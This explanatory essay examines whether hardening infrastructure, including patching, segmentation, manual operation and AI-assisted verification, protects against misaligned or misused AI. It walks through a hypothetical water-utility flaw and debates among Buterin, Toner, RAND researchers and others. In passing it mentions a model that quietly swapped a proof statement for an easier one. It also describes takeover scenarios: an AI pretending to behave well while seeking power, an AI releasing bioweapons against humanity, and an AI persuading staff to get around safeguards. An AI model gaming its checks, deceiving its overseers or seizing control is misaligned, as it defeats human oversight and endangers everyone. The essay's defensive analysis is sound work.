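# Hardening infrastructure against cyberattack as a hedge against misaligned or misused AI

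## What hardening means and where the argument comes from

In computer security, hardening means making computer systems and the services that depend on them harder to break into, and limiting the damage from break-ins. Banks, hospitals and power companies have long done it to keep out criminals and hostile governments. Some writers on AI safety now also propose it as a hedge against an AI that could cause a catastrophe. If attackers found it hard to disrupt the water, electricity and communications people depend on, a dangerous AI would have fewer means of doing great harm, regardless of who built it or what its goals were. Critics reply that a sufficiently capable AI would find some other way, and that the effort should go into preventing dangerous AI instead.

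Some definitions of hardening are broader than others. *Hardening* (2025), from the open-source software security foundation OpenSSF, quotes a standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that covers only patching flaws and switching off unneeded services. OpenSSF itself counts anything that reduces vulnerabilities or mitigates risks. The argument about AI uses a still broader definition, which includes what happens after defences fail.

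### One flaw, from discovery to repair

In a hypothetical case, a town's water utility buys a remote-access program so that one engineer can cover the night shift from home, adjusting the pumps and the chlorine dosing. The program requires a username and password, but because of a programming mistake, it skips the password check whenever the username exceeds a certain length. Neither the utility nor the company that makes the program knows about the mistake.

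The mistake is a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software, hardware or configuration that lets an attacker do what the system should forbid. The login page is part of the utility's attack surface, meaning all the points where an attacker could try to enter or affect the system. Staff email and the laptop that the pump supplier's technician plugs in twice a year are also part of it. The login page gives access to operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and switches. NIST notes that every kind of critical infrastructure contains operational technology. An attacker who broke into these computers could change the water that comes out of customers' taps, while a break-in at the billing office might lose the utility its customer records.

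In January someone finds the mistake. Before they can use it, they have to work out which username gets past the check without crashing the program, and which commands the pump controllers will accept. Once they have a working method, they have an exploit. The flaw is still a zero-day, a vulnerability for which the maker has issued no fix, so even a very careful utility has nothing to install. Souppaya and Scarfone (2022) point out in NIST's *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* that an organisation accepts this sort of risk by default when it uses software, since any program may contain flaws its users do not know about.

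In March a security researcher finds the same mistake and tells the maker. In April the maker releases a patch, a change to the software that removes the vulnerability, along with a notice describing the problem. The danger then rises before it falls, because attackers are more likely to develop exploits once a flaw is public, as Souppaya and Scarfone observe, and the patch protects only machines where someone has installed it.

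The utility does not install the patch in April. It has to wait for a planned outage, test the new version against its pump controllers, and update other software to work with it. Souppaya and Scarfone list all of these as ordinary reasons for delay. They also list worse ones. A maker can take months to produce a patch, and will never produce one for a product it has stopped supporting. Managers often resist patching because it means scheduled downtime and risks more if something goes wrong. The utility installs the patch in July. For most of six months, anyone with the exploit could have reached the pumps, and for the last three of those months the flaw was public.

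### Four ways to harden the same utility

The hardening in the story so far consists of removing flaws, which includes looking for mistakes before attackers do, writing better code, and installing patches. Souppaya and Scarfone stress that a patch or a newer version has the advantage of eliminating the vulnerability completely while leaving the program's functions in place. The utility could also eliminate it by uninstalling the remote-access program, but then the engineer would have to drive in at night. However, the utility can only patch a flaw that someone on the defending side has found.

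A utility can also limit what an intruder can reach after a break-in. It can divide its network into segments, with a firewall between the remote-access program and the dosing equipment. It can also allow the night engineer's account to change pump speeds but not to raise the chlorine past a safe limit. Security engineers call this second measure the principle of least privilege, which means giving everyone only the access their job requires. Both measures help against flaws that nobody has discovered yet, but they rely on software and settings that can have flaws of their own.

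Hardening also includes detecting intruders and ejecting them. A monitoring program could flag a username four thousand characters long, or a login at three in the morning from a country where the utility has no staff. These alerts do little good unless someone responds quickly, for example by cutting the connection within a minute.

The last kind of hardening is keeping essential services running by isolating their systems or operating them by hand. Staff disconnect the control network from the outside world, turn the valves and measure out the chlorine themselves, so the town still has water even if an intruder controls every computer in the building. This requires equipment that can be operated manually and enough people who know how to use it, but the utility bought remote access partly so that it could employ fewer of those people. Manual operation lies outside the usual definitions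 of security, but it matters a lot to the argument about AI because it does not require the defenders to be better programmers than the attacker.

### Two dangers, one set of defences

Proponents want hardening to protect against both misaligned and misused AI. A misaligned AI pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. An AI is misused when people deliberately use it to cause harm.

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022), a guide to analysing risks that could permanently curtail humanity's prospects, describes the dangers of both misaligned and misused AI. An agent with more power can accomplish more of its goals, so an AI with the wrong goals has a reason to acquire power, and perhaps to pretend to be well-behaved in the meantime. Even if that problem were solved, malicious people could still use an AI to cause destruction, and stealing and spreading a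 powerful system might take no more than copying a file. They would not need to steal an open-weight model, because anyone can download its parameters and run it without the developer's safeguards.

Measures aimed at the source of an attack tend to address either misaligned AI or misused AI, but not both. Better training might give an AI the aims its developers intended, but an AI that faithfully follows instructions is still dangerous if a murderer is giving them. The threat of prison deters some people but presumably would not deter an AI. The repaired login page, by contrast, rejects the overlong username no matter who sends it or why, so the utility does not have to know whether the sender is a ransom gang, a foreign army or a runaway AI.

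Motive still matters in some ways. A ransom gang will usually move on when a target becomes too hard to attack, but an attacker set on poisoning one particular town may not. There is also no need to break in if the utility itself has installed an AI to run the pumps and given it a valid password. Patching the login page does nothing in that case, but monitoring, manual operation and limits on access might still help.

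### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Hendrycks and Mazeika divide risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability, terms they borrow from general risk analysis and from disaster and emergency management. This division recurs in the dispute over hardening. A hazard is a source of danger, exposure is the extent to which people, property or systems lie in its way, and vulnerability is how susceptible they are to damage when it reaches them. In their example, the owner of a chemical plant can reduce the hazard by using less dangerous chemicals, reduce exposure by building the plant far from where people live, or reduce vulnerability by giving the workers protective clothing. They write risk as the three multiplied together, but say the multiplication sign only indicates that they interact.

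"Vulnerability" has a broader meaning here than in computer security, where it means a particular flaw, such as the login mistake. A risk analyst would call the whole town vulnerable if it could not get drinking water without its computers, even if nobody had found a flaw in them.

With AI, the hazard is the dangerous AI, alone or together with the person directing it. Better training, controls on who gets access, and decisions not to build certain systems all act on the hazard. Hardening mostly reduces exposure, for example by segmenting the network, and vulnerability, for example by making it possible to run pumps by hand. But hardening can also reduce the hazard. An AI developer that secures its own computers so that nobody can steal a dangerous model reduces the hazard for everyone else.

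Hendrycks and Mazeika then add a further factor, the ability to cope with an accident or recover from it, and write that this ability "may be zero" if humanity loses control of a strong AI. A flooded town rebuilds with help from towns that stayed dry, but that help would be missing if an AI controlled the helpers' systems as well. They are right to say "may", because how much ability to cope remained would depend on what the AI controlled. Isolation and manual operation are attempts to keep some systems out of its control.

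### Where the idea came from

Researchers argued that cybersecurity belongs within AI safety before they argued that it could stop a dangerous AI. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) divided safety research in machine learning (ML), the technique behind modern AI, into four areas. Three concern the AI system itself: withstanding unusual or hostile conditions, monitoring, and alignment, which means giving the system the right objectives. The fourth, "systemic safety", concerns the system's surroundings and includes "ML for Cybersecurity".

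They gave several reasons. AI systems run alongside ordinary software, so an attacker who breaks the software might take control of the AI. Some AI systems would be unsuitable for wide release and would have to be kept on secure computers. AI could also make attacks more frequent, faster and stealthier, and attacks could require much less skill if someone adapted a good model to hacking. They called the severity of this last risk speculative. They proposed using AI to detect intruders, find flaws in code and eventually repair them, and they asked researchers to stick to techniques that are "clearly defensive".

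A year later Hendrycks and Mazeika listed the same line of work as "ML for Cyberdefense". Two of their three reasons repeat the earlier ones, that thieves could copy and spread a dangerous AI and that hackers could hijack a safe one. The third is that large automated attacks on power grids and other infrastructure could push great powers into conflict, and countries in conflict seek devastating new weapons, including AI. In a rough scoring of twelve research problems, cyberdefence was the only one to get the top mark for tractability, but one of only three that did not get the top mark for importance.

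Both papers count cyberdefence as safety work, but neither argues that well-defended water plants would defeat a misaligned AI. They focus more on the risk that poor security would let a dangerous AI loose, or help start a war in which somebody builds one. Hendrycks and Mazeika come closest when they argue that removing vulnerabilities makes attacks take more resources, makes adversaries less likely to try, and could help even against a hypothetical strong AI. But there they are discussing vulnerabilities in AI systems, not in infrastructure such as water plants.

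Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the Ethereum blockchain, named the broader programme "d/acc" in *My techno-optimism* (2023). At the time, "effective accelerationists", or e/acc, who wanted technology to advance as fast as possible, were arguing with people who feared that AI might kill everyone. The "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential. D/acc, also called defensive acceleration, means speeding up technologies that protect, ahead of those that harm or concentrate power. It aims to shift the offence-defence balance, which is how easy it is to attack relative to defending at a given state of technology. Buterin credits the core idea to earlier work on "differential technology development" in the literature of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

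Much of the case in *My techno-optimism* is political. Buterin argued that Switzerland could devolve so much power to its cantons partly because mountains made it hard to invade, and that a more secure internet would similarly leave less reason to violate people's privacy to catch individual hackers. Computer security is one of four fields of defence in the essay, alongside large-scale physical protection, protection against disease, and protection against misinformation. Buterin thought the state of computer security was "pretty terrible" but saw progress in secure chips inside phones, browsers that wall programs off from a user's files, and replacements for passwords. He also thought d/acc was worth pursuing even if the fears about AI turned out to be largely unfounded. He argued in detail only later that defences might hold against a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability.

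The essay did not settle the debate, but it pleased both sides, which Rob Wiblin called a very rare accomplishment when he interviewed Buterin for 80,000 Hours. Just over a year later, in *d/acc* (2025), Buterin restated the goal as technology that keeps people safe without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs)" are in charge. He also suggested holding owners legally liable for the harm done when an AI takes over their equipment, which would give the water utility a strong reason to patch in April.

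The criticism Buterin found most compelling was that people could build all these defences with fifty years to prepare, but if AI will match humans in three years and reach superintelligence three years after that, somebody also has to slow the dangerous work down. Buterin, who named d/acc, largely accepted that defence alone is not enough when the risk is high and time is short. If liability proved too weak, he would favour creating the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two.

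Almost everyone in this dispute thinks the utility should fix its broken login page. They disagree about how much the repair would help against an AI much more capable than the defenders. To cause a catastrophe, such an AI, or a person using one, would need to complete a sequence of steps, and only some of the possible sequences include breaking into infrastructure. The value of hardening depends on whether blocking those sequences would prevent the AI from causing a catastrophe, only delay it, or lead it to use a sequence the defenders hadn't blocked.

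## The case that defences can deny a dangerous AI victory

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, is a detailed story about an American company that builds superhuman AI by 2027 and the AI turns against it. In one ending, the company slows down and the result is close to utopia, at least for Americans. In the other, the company races China and the AI kills everyone by 2030.

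In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin argued that humanity's chances in such a fight are much better than the scenario suggests. He objected that the leading AI acquires "godlike economic and destructive powers" while everyone else's capabilities stay roughly the same, even though people in the bad ending have cured cancer and ageing by 2029 and can upload their minds to computers. Most critics had disputed the scenario's dates. Buterin also expects superhuman AI later than 2027, and thinks more time strengthens his case, but he set that dispute aside.

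Buterin agrees that many of the defences he proposes look unrealistic in today's world on a short timeline. But he argues that if AI lets an attacker transform the world in four years, it should also let defenders do remarkable things in that time. A water utility that is slow to install patches today could presumably install one in an afternoon with a superintelligence's help, so its current slowness doesn't refute his argument. That slowness would matter a great deal, though, if AI became very good at breaking into water systems some years before it became good at rebuilding them.

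### Both sides get the AI

In the scene where everyone dies, an AI named Consensus-1 releases a dozen biological weapons that spread without symptoms, triggers them with a chemical spray once almost everyone is infected, and sends drones after the survivors. Buterin reviewed the defences that people are already developing against airborne disease: filtered air, germ-killing ultraviolet lamps, sensors that detect an infection within hours, and ways to strengthen the immune system.

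Buterin guesses that better air could cut a disease's transmission by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by 3, and a simple boost to the airways' immune defences by 1.5, which multiply to 18. He gives the total as perhaps 10 to 20 and says this would stop even measles. An outbreak dies out if each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. For measles, R0, the average number of people one infected person would infect if nobody were immune, is usually estimated at 12 to 18, so a factor of 18 would be about enough to stop it but a factor of 10 would not. A superintelligence might also design something that spreads better than measles. Still, sensors that could spot unfamiliar viruses would make it hard to infect the world unnoticed, as the plan in the story requires.

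Buterin admits that none of this covers mosquito-sized drones or mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules. He thinks neither would give an AI a sudden, clean victory.

He expects the world's second-strongest AI to install the lamps, filters and sensors in buildings. He reasons that it can do this if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories and solar farms by 2030.

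This depends heavily on how far behind the runner-up is, which Buterin had worried about a year earlier in his interview with 80,000 Hours. If one AI starts out twice as capable as another and both double every year, the leader is still twice as capable a decade later. But if each AI's rate of improvement grows with the square of its capability, then in this highly simplified model the leader's capability becomes infinite in the time the follower's takes to double. Buterin's worst case was a single discovery, perhaps nanotechnology or a much better algorithm, that let whoever made it find all the other improvements first.

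His 2025 essay accepts that defence is unrealistic "precisely in those worlds where one actor gets very far ahead". Nobody knows whether one actor will. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a later scenario from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has several rival AIs, but the group still considers a fast jump to superintelligence highly plausible. For defence to work, the second-strongest AI would also have to be on humanity's side, which is a separate problem.

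### Finding the flaws before release

Buterin thinks that defenders have a strong advantage in computer security in the long run. Many people, including professionals, think instead that real security is unachievable and that defenders can only patch quickly and keep some exploits of their own as a deterrent.

He reasons that if only attackers have a superintelligent bug finder, they will find many bugs, and he expects this to happen in the short term. Once anyone can run one, however, developers can check every version before releasing it, and an attacker with an equally good tool will find no bugs left in the finished program. The maker of the remote-access program would have caught the username mistake in its own tests, so the utility would never have installed the flawed version. This argument assumes that attackers' tools are not much better than developers', and it does not cover old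 software that nobody checks again.

The evidence in Buterin's 2025 essay was thin. He cited progress in isolating programs from each other and a falling trend in bugs per thousand lines of code. The trend came from a survey by an AI research tool and assumed top-quality security techniques. Mozilla later took a similar view in *The zero-days are numbered* (2026), after an AI model found 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser. The security expert Schneier (2026) agreed in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, assuming that defenders can write patches and get them to users quickly.

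Buterin still expects some bugs to survive, because people will go on writing sloppy code where security isn't critical and because it can be hard to work out what people want a program to do. He says neither reason applies to the question "can an attacker gain root access to the thing keeping us alive?", where root access means full control of the computer. This is only partly right for a water utility. Whether a stranger can log in is a fairly simple question, but a command to raise the chlorine could be an emergency measure or an attack, depending on what the staff intend.

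Buterin also argues that anyone who believes in superintelligence should expect it to write code without such holes. *AI 2027* describes a hundred million superintelligent copies thinking thousands of times faster than people. If all of them together can't write such code, he says, then superintelligence is much weaker than the story supposes. That seems right, but it doesn't show that defenders will have such code, because the copies belong to the leading AI and somebody else's AI has to write the utility's software.

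In *Vitalik: What is the key to the next phase of Ethereum?* (2026), Buterin called AI bug-finding a severe but transitional problem and set out one way past it. Formal verification means stating a property of a program as a mathematical theorem and having a computer check a proof of it. The maker of the remote-access program could prove that nobody gets past the login page without the right password, whatever the length of the username. Such proofs used to take too much work for most programmers. AI can now write them, and since the checking is automatic, a person only has to read the statement at the end and make sure it is the right one. (One model that Buterin used replaced the statement with an easier one.)

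Formal verification can still leave software vulnerable. In one partly verified cryptographic library, a bug in a section whose proof was unfinished produced different keys on different machines. Programmers also forget to specify properties that matter. Even a flawless proof about the code may not stop someone a few metres away from working out the secret key from fluctuations in the chip's electrical signals.

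For these reasons Buterin expects software to split into a small, heavily verified secure core and everything else, which could be buggy because it would run with only the permissions it needs. At the utility, the core would include the program that caps the chlorine dose but not the one that draws up the staff rota.

### An attack that might partly fail

Buterin thinks a full biological attack would be extremely dangerous whatever anyone did, short of moving human minds into robots. But he argues that defences can be useful well before they are good enough to win a war with an AI, because a high probability that an attack would at least partly fail could deter the AI from trying it.

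Consensus-1, the AI in the story, already runs most of the world when it decides to kill everyone, so it has a lot to lose. If its attack only partly succeeded, the survivors would know it was hostile and have strong reason to destroy its data centres or help a rival. If it thought a partial failure was likely, it might prefer to keep building factories around people, as it does for three months before the attack.

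Deterrence would work better against this AI than against most attackers. An AI that expected its developers to replace it next month would have less to lose by attacking, and a very patient one could wait for the defences to decay. A person who wanted to kill as many people as possible might be satisfied with an attack that partly failed. Fear of failure would do little to deter attackers like these, so the defences would have to stop the attack or limit the damage.

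### What the defences depend on

Buterin gives three preconditions for defences that would protect more than a small community of hobbyists. Local authorities, human or AI, must run physical security, and Consensus-1 must not control all of them. Consensus-1 must be unable to hack every country's or city's defences and disable them immediately. It also must not control the world's information so thoroughly that nobody wants to do the work of defending themselves.

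He thinks local control is possible but not assured. Some countries already have centralised police forces, and governments might get lazy and all depend on Palantir, an American data-analysis company. They could instead choose a mixture of locally developed and open-source technology. He sees this as a choice people still have to make in the next few years.

The precondition about hacking doesn't require perfect security. An AI could break into many cities' systems and still fail if enough others held out. But if a thousand separately owned utilities use the same remote-access program, they share any flaw in its login page and may amount to a single target. Local control of physical security helps only if the localities don't all use the same software, or if they can operate without it.

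To counter AI persuasion, Buterin wants a less uniform supply of information and AI that runs on a person's own device and acts in that person's interest. Taiwan's Message Checker app, which scans for dubious links and rumours on the user's phone, is an early example. A superintelligent persuader would then face a person with a slightly less superintelligent adviser. Buterin concedes that getting everyone to use such tools in time would be very hard, but he thinks it might be enough to reach the politicians, civil servants and programmers who make the important decisions, many of whom already consult several AIs. This is the least developed part of his case, since it again needs an uncorrupted adviser nearly as capable as the persuader.

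### Limits on any intelligence

Buterin relies mostly on AI making defenders stronger. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, an essay on their report for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer and Heitzenrater start from obstacles they expect to remain however intelligent the attacker is. They want to challenge the fatalism of people who think a superintelligence would be nearly omnipotent.

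They look for three kinds of limits. The first comes from computational complexity, where some problems take too many steps to solve in any reasonable time. The second comes from information theory, which limits what anyone can learn from a message, even with unlimited time. The third is limits on manipulating the physical world. Engineers would use these limits as "primitives", the basic building blocks of a secure system, and combine them into protocols that people could use in practice. They would also write down exactly what they assume the attacker can do, as security engineers do with human attackers.

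In their example, Alice and Bob want to exchange a message while an AI called AIvan tries to intercept it. If AIvan can find keys stored on networked computers, Alice and Bob move the keys offline. As his assumed abilities grow, they add shielding that blocks electromagnetic signals, then encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Once AIvan can invent new physics, they fall back on a one-time pad, a random key that is as long as the message and used only once.

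The one-time pad is an example of a hard limit. Suppose Alice sends a four-letter order to Bob at a pumping station and shifts each letter by a separate random amount. These shifts are the key. For any four-letter word, some key turns it into the text AIvan sees, and every key was equally likely. The text gives him no clue whether the order was OPEN or SHUT, and a bigger computer wouldn't help. But Alice and Bob have to share the key beforehand without AIvan getting a copy. The pad also doesn't prevent tampering. If AIvan already knows that the order is OPEN, he can alter the letters so that Bob reads SHUT, unless Alice and Bob add a separate check.

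Most encryption has weaker foundations than this, because it relies on problems that mathematicians believe are hard, without a proof that no quicker method exists. Buterin himself has since warned that AI could erode the security margin of some cryptographic systems. He thinks AI is unlikely to break existing algorithms completely, according to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Warns AI May Weaken Some Cryptographic Systems* (2026), but some systems may need longer keys.

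An AI could also get around the mathematics by persuading Bob. Vermeer and Heitzenrater treat people as a "side channel", a way of bypassing the protection, and argue that persuasion is uncertain and risks exposing the AI. They suggest requiring several people to approve an action or splitting a secret between them. Suppose the utility divides the key to its chlorine override among five employees, any three of whom can use it, and an AI has a one in five chance of persuading each of them. If their decisions are independent, its chance of persuading at least three is about 6 percent, and anyone who refuses can raise the alarm. But an argument that persuades one employee may well persuade the others, in which case 6 percent is too low.

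Vermeer and Heitzenrater hypothesise that such safeguards "might deny, delay, and expose" what a superintelligent AI was doing, by forcing it to spend more time, computing power or energy and making it easier to catch. They say that researchers still have to formalise and test this. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a commentary on the report, objects that human attackers can already get past several of the proposed safeguards. Protecting a town is also much harder than protecting one message, because the AI can choose among many computers and people, most of them with no one-time pad.

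### Armouring sheep and hunting wolves

Buterin wants more defences that "armor the sheep" and fewer that "hunt down all the wolves". The first kind makes likely victims harder to hurt, for instance by securing login pages, filtering the air in schools, or keeping pumps that people can work by hand. The second kind finds everyone who might attack and stops them first. People who worry that a future technology could let almost anyone cause a catastrophe often conclude that one dominant power would have to watch the whole world.

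Buterin has two objections to relying on hunting down dangerous AIs. First, without a dominant power, nobody can do this everywhere, and states that build up the means to try will alarm each other. Second, a powerful AI might take over a system that can inspect and disable computers anywhere, and use it to attack. Defences such as air filters would be much less useful to an attacker who hijacked them.

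Another RAND report by Vermeer offers some support for this. He considered ways to fight a rogue AI that had already spread around the world, including a "hunter/killer AI" to pursue it. He judged that existing technical tools were unlikely to be reliable, and that a hunter could itself get out of control. That is a reason to prepare before an AI escapes, though preparation could also include better training and tighter control of AI.

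The same worry leads Buterin to reject the plan of winning the race by building one dominant AI and making sure it is aligned. If the alignment failed, nobody else would be strong enough to resist. He thinks political pressure would probably tie such an AI closely to the military, which would make many alignment methods less likely to work. He points out that even in the happy ending of *AI 2027*, humanity's survival still depends on a single superintelligent mind continuing to behave well, and it isn't clear how people could end that dependence.

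Buterin wants capable AI spread widely enough that nobody gets far ahead, and he thinks blanket hostility to open-weight models is risky. This is hard to reconcile with his worry about misuse, because the models that help a small country defend itself are also available to murderers. He answers that defences have to be good enough to cope, but he does not go as far as saying that people should speed up the most advanced AI as long as they do it in the open.

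He still supports much of the usual AI safety programme. He favours slowing down superintelligence, because it is less risky if it arrives in ten years than in three, and less risky still in thirty. He also favours a treaty on the most advanced computer hardware, and notes that secure-chip technology would also help check that countries comply. Military-adjacent actors worry him most, so he insists that the treaty must not exempt them. He supports rules that make AI companies more transparent, and alignment research except where it slides into making AI more capable. He calls his own arguments speculative and says nobody should act as if they were nearly certain, and he thinks the same of *AI 2027*.

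## The case that hardening buys time

Buterin wants defences that could frustrate even a superintelligence. Some other advocates of hardening have the more modest aim of preparing society to survive the spread of dangerous AI capabilities, which they expect to reach people who will misuse them, while developers keep working to make the models safer. For the water utility, this means fixing the flaw in its login page and practising manual operation before an ordinary ransomware gang has an AI that can find the flaw.

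### Why restrictions wear out

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (April 2025), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, rejects the conclusion of an argument common among people who work on AI safety, though she thinks its premises are basically right. The premises are that AI could make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release a new bioweapon as it gets better at coding and science, that some people will try, that society can't reliably stop them today, and that a single success could kill thousands or millions. The conclusion she rejects is that the only option is to keep models with these abilities away from most people for good.

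She was responding to a plan by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to track advanced chips, guard the parameters of dangerous models against theft, and build in safeguards that make models less likely to help with attacks. Toner thinks each of these could have a place, but she objects to relying on them indefinitely, because the cost of training the best model keeps rising while the cost of matching any particular model falls quickly. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. By one estimate, the computing to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that.

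Toner wrote that something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip only a couple of years later. The delay may be shorter, since a finding in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, from August 2025, is that models small enough for consumer hardware match the best AI within a year.

This makes AI unlike nuclear weapons. Toner imagines a world in which a bomb needs less uranium every year. At first, governments could watch the mines and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Similarly, a rule about the most powerful models only has to cover the few organisations that can afford to train them. But a rule about any model that can help a novice hack a power grid would have to cover more people each year, so it would become more intrusive and less effective.

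Many supporters of open-source AI are content to stop there. Toner isn't, because the attacks would still be coming.

### Preparing before the capability spreads

Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability appearing in the best models and appearing in widely available ones. During this time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

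For cybersecurity, she suggests a massive effort to teach infrastructure operators which attacks to expect and help them rework their defences. She would also encourage companies to build the abilities of the newest models into widely used defensive software before attackers get equivalent models, and she wants plans for how the whole economy would recover from a major attack. For biology, her suggestions include screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing broad-spectrum antivirals, stockpiling protective equipment and monitoring for outbreaks. Much of this work needs no AI. She says these aren't the right recommendations, since she isn't an expert in either field, but they show the scale she has in mind.

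One way to lengthen the buffer is to delay the spread of a capability, for instance by keeping new models private for months or years before anyone releases an open equivalent. The other is to forecast the capability earlier, so that preparation can start before any model has it. Toner thought that models able to help novices make known pathogens were already foreseeable enough in April 2025 for preparation to begin.

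Her disagreement with people who want to restrict access is therefore smaller than it first looks. She has found that many of them, when pressed, only want what she wants, which is to delay open releases by a year or two and give defenders time to adapt.

### Changing the AI or changing its surroundings

Bernardi and colleagues worked out a more general version of this idea a year earlier. They distinguish "capability-modifying" interventions, which affect what AI systems can do and who gets them, from adaptation, which reduces the harm from a given capability once it has spread to a given extent. They compare this to climate policy, where mitigation means cutting emissions and adaptation means coping with the warming that happens anyway.

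People who argue for hardening infrastructure also want safeguards on AI models. Safeguards aren't enough alone, because some developers will leave them out, small teams can cheaply remove them from models whose parameters they hold, and thieves can steal models. Safeguards also block some good uses. For example, a model that knows no virology is less useful to medical students as well as to bioterrorists.

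Bernardi and colleagues trace harm through a chain of events in which someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use does initial harm, and that harm leads to wider damage. Adaptation can interrupt the last three steps through what they call avoidance, defence and remedy, respectively. In their example, a criminal uses AI to write emails that trick a company's staff into giving away access to secret files. The company can make its employees' contact details harder to find (avoidance), train staff to spot such emails and limit who can open the files (defence), or plant false documents among the real ones so that stolen files are less useful (remedy).

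One of the three threats they work through is a terrorist group using AI to attack critical infrastructure. This worries them because such a group may fear retaliation less than a government would. For avoidance, they suggest international agreements to track and prosecute attackers, and better detection of intruders. For defence, they suggest using AI to find and patch flaws, and having organisations share information about attacks. Their remedies include backup power for hospitals, drills for restarting the electricity grid, and compensation schemes to spread the cost. The categories are a bit loose, since detecting intruders could also count as defence.

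For the water utility, the remedies would be manual operation and perhaps tanks of clean water. Bernardi and colleagues present their examples as an aid to brainstorming and don't claim that any particular measure would work well. The framework can therefore be used to identify possible defences, but not to estimate how much protection they would give.

They also say society must repeatedly identify a risk, choose a response, carry it out and check whether it worked. They call the capacity to do this "resilience". Smoking is a discouraging precedent because society took decades to act after people widely understood the harm. Society has much less time to respond to AI, and some damage may be permanent if it goes unchecked even briefly.

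### A good end state doesn't make the transition safe

In *The End-State Fallacy*, Dan Lahav, who runs the AI security company Irregular, agrees with optimists that AI might eventually check every line of code and patch flaws faster than attackers can use them. But he thinks it is a mistake to expect this in the next few years, because AI is currently strengthening attackers faster than defenders. He wants a deliberate effort to speed up cyberdefence in particular.

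Buterin would agree about the short term, but the distinction between the short and long term matters a lot for policy. Even if a water utility will have excellent software in ten years, an attacker could still use its systems to poison a town next year.

Some expect the transition to favour attackers less strongly. *AI in Cyber Conflict*, an essay published by the Irregular Warfare Initiative, argues that AI makes attacks more efficient but not much more effective, and that defenders probably have more to gain from automation. But the advantage it describes for defence is long-term, and attackers may still find openings in the meantime.

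In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) accept that buffers are useful but point out that a buffer doesn't provide a plan for using the time. They compare it to a Covid lockdown. China kept the virus out for about two years, but its vaccines were weaker than Western mRNA vaccines and many vulnerable old people hadn't taken them, so a large wave of deaths followed when the restrictions ended. Restricting access to AI could leave utilities and hospitals similarly exposed.

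Ee and Kraprayoon propose a government-backed programme modelled on Operation Warp Speed, the American effort to produce Covid vaccines. It would begin by choosing whom to help first. They would put energy, water, transport and communications ahead of places like shopping malls, which the official definition of critical infrastructure also covers. They would also consider how long each service takes to recover, because a grid with good fail-safes might be back in hours but a damaged water plant could take days. Software that many sectors share would also get priority.

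Next, somebody has to turn a model that is good at hacking into a tool a water utility can use. National laboratories could test such tools on simulated copies of control systems, where a mistake wouldn't cut off anyone's water. ARPA-H, an American health research agency, is already spending more than $40 million on a similar effort for hospitals. Finally, engineers would have to install the tools alongside the staff, because many of these organisations can't afford people with the right skills. Ee and Kraprayoon doubt that the market will do this without help. Small utilities are not very attractive customers, and they have survived with weak security partly because there weren't enough skilled attackers to target them, which AI could quickly change.

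Buffers also have drawbacks. They delay useful products, make it harder for outsiders to check developers' claims about their models, and divide organisations into those with access and those without. A buffer that nobody uses would have these drawbacks and few of the benefits.

### How long the buffer lasts

The lag between closed and open-weight models roughly measures the buffer in cybersecurity. Once anyone can download a model, its developer can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model.

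Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index that the research group Epoch AI built from tests of hacking ability. In October 2026 the top open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives its score as 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). By October the best closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores are based on only a few tests.

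Those six to seven months count back from October, but Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in August, so the gap between releases was more like four or five months. This is close to other estimates. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared release dates in July 2026 and found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested one of the same models, GLM-5.2, released in June, and judged its hacking ability similar to that of a closed model released in February. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* reported that the gap had broadly held. Kimi's weights were released in November, five months after Claude Mythos 5, the Anthropic model it matched.

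The lag between open-weight and closed models seems to be longer for hacking than for general ability. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro only 93 days behind the closed models on general ability.

A single number can obscure differences between skills, though. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports Z.ai's own figures, in which GLM-5.3 slightly beat Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a test of finding vulnerabilities, 84.5 percent to 83.8, but trailed it on a test of building exploits, 54.4 percent to 78.0. Defenders had apparently run out of time on finding vulnerabilities but still had some left on building exploits.

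These tests show how models compare, but they are much less informative about what a model could do to a real utility. AISI's simulated networks had no staff trying to remove the intruder and no penalty for setting off alarms. However, AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. Price also matters, since a full run against one of the simulated networks cost about $85 with the closed models but an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open model.

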